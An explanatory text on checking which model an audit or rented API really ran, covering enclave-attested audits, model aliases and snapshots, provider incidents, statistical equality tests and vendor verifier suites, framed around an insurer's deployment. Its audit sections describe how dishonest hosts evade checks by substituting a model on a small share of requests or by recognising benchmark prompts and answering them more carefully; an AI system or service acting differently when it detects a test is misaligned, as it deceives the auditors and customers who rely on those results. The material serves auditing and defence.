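A digest in an evaluation report is only as trustworthy as the person who wrote it there. An evaluator could test one model and write down the digest of another, by mistake or on purpose. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose letting hardware make the connection. Their method uses a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software is running inside. An audit then has four steps:

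1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs an attestation covering both.
2. The developer and the auditor check this attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's material.
3. The enclave computes the digests of the model, the code and the questions, and runs the test.
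4. It publishes the overall result in a public log, with an attestation that links the result to those digests.

Anyone with the model files can compute their digest and look for a result with the same digest. If the model is private, the developer can run the service in another enclave, which does not start if the model's digest differs from the audited one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a four-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with a GPU and with an ordinary server using the same number of processor cores as the enclave.

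| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mostly because it needed a larger machine. By the table's figures, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that ratio is for the ordinary processor. The GPU ran the model at 16-bit precision, which probably explains part of its higher accuracy.

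If the insurance team's test produced 500 replies of 300 tokens each, the enclave would take about 23 hours and cost $8.70, compared with 12 minutes and 18 cents on the GPU. That is affordable for a result that many companies will rely on, but the enclave would be impractical for a test with millions of tokens or a model too large for its memory. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they haven't measured it.

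Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave. An audit can run on hardware from several makers, so each user can choose which attestation to believe. But a single broken enclave could then expose the private model or the test questions.

The proposal is weakest on quantization. Because the prototype can't hold the full model, an enclave can first quantize it and attest that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the full model and present the audit of the small one as a valid approximation. Most quantized files on a hub lack such proof of origin, but the attestation can't prove that the two versions behave alike. Kaya's and Kadadekar's results are good reasons to doubt that they do, so the audit should run on the version that customers will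 use.

The insurance team doesn't need an enclave to test `heron-8b`, since it trusts its own staff and already has the files. Example-lab might want one to show customers that its published safety score came from the files in its signed manifest. The team could then compare the digest with its mirror and spend its three weeks testing the letters and privacy risks that example-lab never tested.

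## Checking which model a remote service runs

Suppose the insurance company receives thousands of extra letters after a winter storm and rents capacity from a hosting service that advertises `heron-8b`. The team's program sends each letter to the service's API, the interface through which programs make requests, and gets back a draft reply. The weights stay on the host's servers, so the team has no file to hash or manifest to verify. It has only the name it requested, the name the service returns and the text of the reply. The host could be running the March files, a four-bit copy, a newer version or a cheaper model.

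Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are even less able to check which model they're getting, because they can't download the weights of these companies' main models and run their own copy for comparison.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name that the provider can later point at a different model, much as an owner can move `main` on a hub. A snapshot is a name for one fixed version. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot, as these examples from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and Google's guide to its model names show.

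| Name | Provider | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| `chat-latest` | OpenAI | The newest model in ChatGPT |
| `gpt-5.6` | OpenAI | An alias for `gpt-5.6-sol` |
| `claude-opus-4-5` | Anthropic | An alias for the newest dated snapshot of Opus 4.5 |
| `claude-opus-4-6` | Anthropic | One fixed snapshot |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | Google | A stable model, which "usually" doesn't change |

The two Claude names look alike because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the promise doesn't cover the older aliases. OpenAI lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra` under snapshots and aliases for GPT-6 Astra, so customers can't request a dated version. Google also offers "latest" names, which it switches to each new release with two weeks' notice by email.

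The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI announced five `chat-latest` snapshots between 5 May and 7 October 2026, so a program that requested `chat-latest` throughout that period would have used several models without any change to its code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

The drawback of snapshots is that they expire. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail with a 404 error. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. In June 2026, OpenAI notified users of `gpt-5-2025-08-07` that it would shut the model down on 11 December. The insurance team can keep its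 March copy of `heron-8b` indefinitely, but it can't mirror a proprietary snapshot.

### The Gemini name with a date in it

In spring 2025, developers could request an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under a preview name ending in `03-25`, which looked like the name of a fixed snapshot. When Google released an updated preview in May, it announced, in a passage quoted by Hacker News user merksittich, that the earlier version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Code that requested the March model then received the May model without an error.

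Google didn't redirect every route to the March version. The redirect applied to the paid preview, according to a reply in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), while another user still saw the March name in responses from the free experimental version. According to forum user H_Express, Google then removed that route too when it paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* mentions one remaining exception, Google's Vertex platform.

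According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May name as well, to `gemini-2.5-pro`. The reply was to a paying customer who had already noticed worse answers and suspected a switch.

Google had labelled these models as previews or experiments, so developers had some warning that they wouldn't last. merksittich accepted that previews can change but wanted the option to keep the old version, noting that the May version scored slightly lower on almost every benchmark. For a team like the insurer's, an error would have been safer than a response from another model, because an error stops the program before an untested model answers a customer. Google Cloud's *Model versions* now describes such errors as typical for retired models.

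### Different output from the same model

A fixed model snapshot can still produce different output over time. Anthropic keeps the weights the same for each model ID but may change the surrounding infrastructure, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token from the model's probabilities.

In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice.

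Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account, in which the company also denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. By that account, the intended model had stayed the same. Customers could not confirm this, because from outside, a fault that degrades some answers looks much like a provider sending some requests to a cheaper model. The faults were also intermittent, so a customer who tried a few prompts might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

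OpenAI had a comparable fault in 2026. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both worse at understanding images. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. If the insurance company had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned letters during those three days, its results would have reflected a bug that was later fixed.

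Providers also change output deliberately. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* that text from three existing models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that identifies text as machine-written. The model IDs stayed the same. A customer comparing October's answers with November's might detect a difference and wrongly suspect a new model.

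Sometimes a model other than the one requested answers, and the response identifies it. Anthropic's customers can choose to have a second model handle requests that the first model's safety classifier declines. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response's `model` field then names the model that answered. Streamed replies arrive piece by piece, so the opening message can name the wrong model. If the classifier intervenes partway through, that message has already named the original model, and only later entries name its replacement. After a switch, further requests in the same conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour. To account for these switches, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

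### Comparing two sets of answers

The model name a service returns is only the provider's own report, so a customer who wants independent evidence has to examine the answers. One answer is not enough, because a model that chooses words with some randomness can reply differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

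For the rented `heron-8b`, their test would work like this:

1. The team picks a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from the service.
2. It collects the same number from the March files on its own server, using the same settings.
3. It measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. It works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

In the third step, Gao and colleagues compare answers position by position and count the matches. They calculate the distance between the two sets as the average number of matches within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, answers should match about as often across sets as within them, so the distance should be close to zero.

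For example, the team's server might return the one-word answers *calm*, *calm* and *call*, while the service returns *cold*, *cold* and *colt*. Two answers from the same set match in 83% of letter positions on average, and two from different sets always match in two of four, or 50%. The distance is 0.83 + 0.83 − 2 × 0.50, or about 0.67.

Finally, the team can pool all six words and divide them into two groups of three in each of the 20 possible ways. Only the original division, and the same division with the groups swapped, gives a distance as large as 0.67. Chance would therefore produce this result in 2 of 20 cases, or 10%, which is too often to justify an accusation. With hundreds of answers, there are far too many divisions to list, so a program tries a random selection of them.

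Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts with about ten answers each. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, it detected the typical alteration, such as quantization or a watermark, 77.4% of the time. It always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time. It may therefore be harder for an insurer to detect that its host is running last year's version of the same model.

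In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints from nine providers. They compared each with Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven failed. Perplexity failed every test, and on one task its Llama-3 8B was as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

This doesn't mean that eleven providers or endpoints had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from the original weights, which a different sampling setting could explain. Passing doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, but all its endpoints passed, so either those endpoints weren't quantized or the test missed it. Liang co-founded Together AI, and according to the paper, the company didn't learn of the research before publication.

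The test is cheap to run. Auditing the most expensive endpoint on one task cost between $0.14 and $0.93, and auditing the cheapest on all three tasks cost less than $0.02 in total. A customer of a proprietary model has no reference weights, so they have to compare new answers with ones saved earlier from the same service. The test can then show that something has changed since the answers were saved, but not whether the service was running the right model at that time.

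### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later audits have focused on providers with a motive to cheat. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined Gao and colleagues' equality test with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. The researchers applied the equality test to eight model configurations from three providers. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify the service.

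A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. If a service does this for 5% of requests, ten test requests have a 60% chance of all reaching the real model (0.95^10). The team would need 59 requests for a 95% chance of reaching the substitute at least once, and a single odd answer among 59 would hardly affect the average. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also notes that providers can evade audits by recognising benchmark questions. Its test ranks the service's answer among answers from the reference model. If the same model produced them all, every rank is equally likely.

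Another difficulty is telling a different model from the same model with different settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its audit raised an alarm in each case:

| What the service changed | Alarms | Estimated share of substituted answers |
|---|---|---|
| A small change in temperature (randomness) | 8% | 0.04 |
| Randomness switched off | 60% | 0.30 |
| Reasoning effort, from lowest to highest | 61% | 0.14 |
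| The model itself | 78% | 0.53 |

The paper's description of the audit as specific to substitution is fair for small temperature changes, but not for a change in reasoning effort, which raised an alarm almost as often as a new model did. The estimated share separates these two cases better, although the estimate for a complete substitution was only about half. After such an alarm, the insurance team should ask the host about its settings before accusing it of anything.

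*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, companies that pass requests to other providers. Its method builds a reference from endpoints the auditor trusts, so it also works for models without public weights. The benchmark includes 16 models from ten families. If a trusted endpoint has a serving fault, an honest relay could fail the comparison. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some services show users.

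### Token probabilities

A customer with the weights can extract more information from each reply. The customer feeds the service's reply into its own copy of `heron-8b`, one token at a time, and records the probability the model assigns to each token. In a sentence about a claim, the model might give "pay" a 40% chance and "remunerate" one in 10,000. A single "remunerate" is weak evidence, but if the replies contain many such improbable words, another model probably wrote them.

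*API-TAIL* (2026) uses this method to look for partial substitution. The method needs only the returned text, which is useful because services increasingly withhold probabilities. OpenAI, for example, doesn't provide them for GPT-6 Astra. The auditor does need a machine that can run the model, though checking an existing text takes less work than generating one.

Settings are again the main source of false alarms. A high temperature makes improbable words more common even when the right model is running. *API-TAIL* lists other settings that honest providers choose, usually without documenting them, such as repetition penalties and default system prompts. Any of these could look like fraud if the auditor compares the service against only one configuration. For proprietary models, only someone with the weights can use the method.

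### Test suites from the developer

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, it received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published by the company, attributes many of these to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot AI then found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts' APIs, and published the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6.

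The verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings, and stops if it doesn't. It then runs five benchmarks, each chosen to expose a particular kind of fault. For example, a five-minute test of reading text in images catches a broken image pipeline, while long mathematics answers reveal cache errors and quantization damage that don't show up in short ones. Another test checks tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. An earlier version, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

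Such a comparison can lead to a fix. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer ran the earlier verifier on vLLM and couldn't reproduce Moonshot's results. The article recommends using Kimi K2 repositories with chat templates newer than two specific commits. A host with genuine weights could therefore fail the verifier's tests because it had downloaded an old template.

A full run of the suite took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A customer testing somebody else's service doesn't need those GPUs but must pay for many long answers. Moonshot hasn't published the sandbox its agentic coding test needs, so outsiders can't run that part. The suite measures accuracy, so a different model with similar scores could pass. It doesn't test whether the model reveals personal data. A dishonest host could also recognise the public prompts and handle them more carefully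 than a customer's letters.

### Attestation from the hardware

Hardware attestation could identify the files directly. The service loads the model in an enclave, as in an attestable audit, and the chip signs an attestation covering the software, the model's digest and an encryption key. The team checks the signature, compares the digest with its approved manifest and encrypts its letters with that key. Without this encryption, the host could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

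A customer can't add attestation from outside, because the provider has to run the service in an enclave on hardware that supports it. The customer must trust the chip's maker, as with an attestable audit, but here the enclave adds overhead to every reply. Like a signature, an attestation doesn't verify files it doesn't cover, such as a separate chat template.

Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip, but they also need the provider's cooperation and have been much too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

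| Check | What the customer needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers | Reference weights, a trusted endpoint or saved answers | Less than $1 per audit in 2024 | Rare substitutions and the reason for a difference |
| Token probabilities | The weights and a machine to run them | Computing time for each reply | Any substitution in a proprietary model |
| Developer's test suite | Access to the service and the published tests | About 15 hours for Kimi's full suite | A different model with similar scores |
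| Hardware attestation | A provider that offers it | Slower or more expensive serving | Broken hardware security and files outside the statement |

Comparing answers is the best first test for the rented `heron-8b` because the team already has the reference files. Token probabilities are worth checking too if that test raises suspicion. A company that rents only proprietary models has to rely mostly on saved answers and the provider's documentation.

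### A routine for rented models

1. Request a snapshot. The team should look up the name in the provider's documentation, because a date in it doesn't guarantee a fixed version and a missing date doesn't rule one out. It should also put the retirement date in a calendar. The March tests took three weeks, so 60 days' notice leaves time to test a replacement, but two weeks' notice for a preview doesn't. With an open-weight host, the team can ask for the commit hash and precision in writing.

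2. Log the model name that the service returns with every reply, along with the time and the settings. For streamed replies, the log should use the name of the model that finished the answer. A different name is strong evidence that something has changed. The same name is much weaker evidence that nothing has.

3. Run a fixed set of tests on a schedule. The team should save the first answers during the same days as its safety tests, so that both describe the same service. The prompts should resemble its real work, because Gao and colleagues found more failures with coding and instruction tasks than with Wikipedia passages. They should also include invented letters that try to extract personal data, since a general comparison may overlook a change that affects only those. The team shouldn't publish the prompts, and can send them at different times of day alongside ordinary requests.

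4. Decide beforehand which differences call for a new safety evaluation. A test that allows 5% false alarms will produce two or three a year if the team runs it weekly. At 1%, it will produce about one every two years. The team could repeat any failed test with new answers the next day and act only if it fails again.

For the last step, the insurance team might choose these rules:

| What the team sees | What it does |
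|---|---|
| A new returned name, or notice that an alias has moved | The full safety tests before further use |
| Two failed comparisons in a row | A question to the provider and a short paired test |
| More leaks of personal data than in the approved results | An immediate stop, then the full safety tests |
| A provider's notice of a fault or fix | New tests of the affected functions |

The team should write the rules down before the storm season, while nobody is waiting for replies and a three-week delay is easier to accept. If a rule requires an immediate stop, the company can keep answering letters with the March files on its own server, though more slowly.
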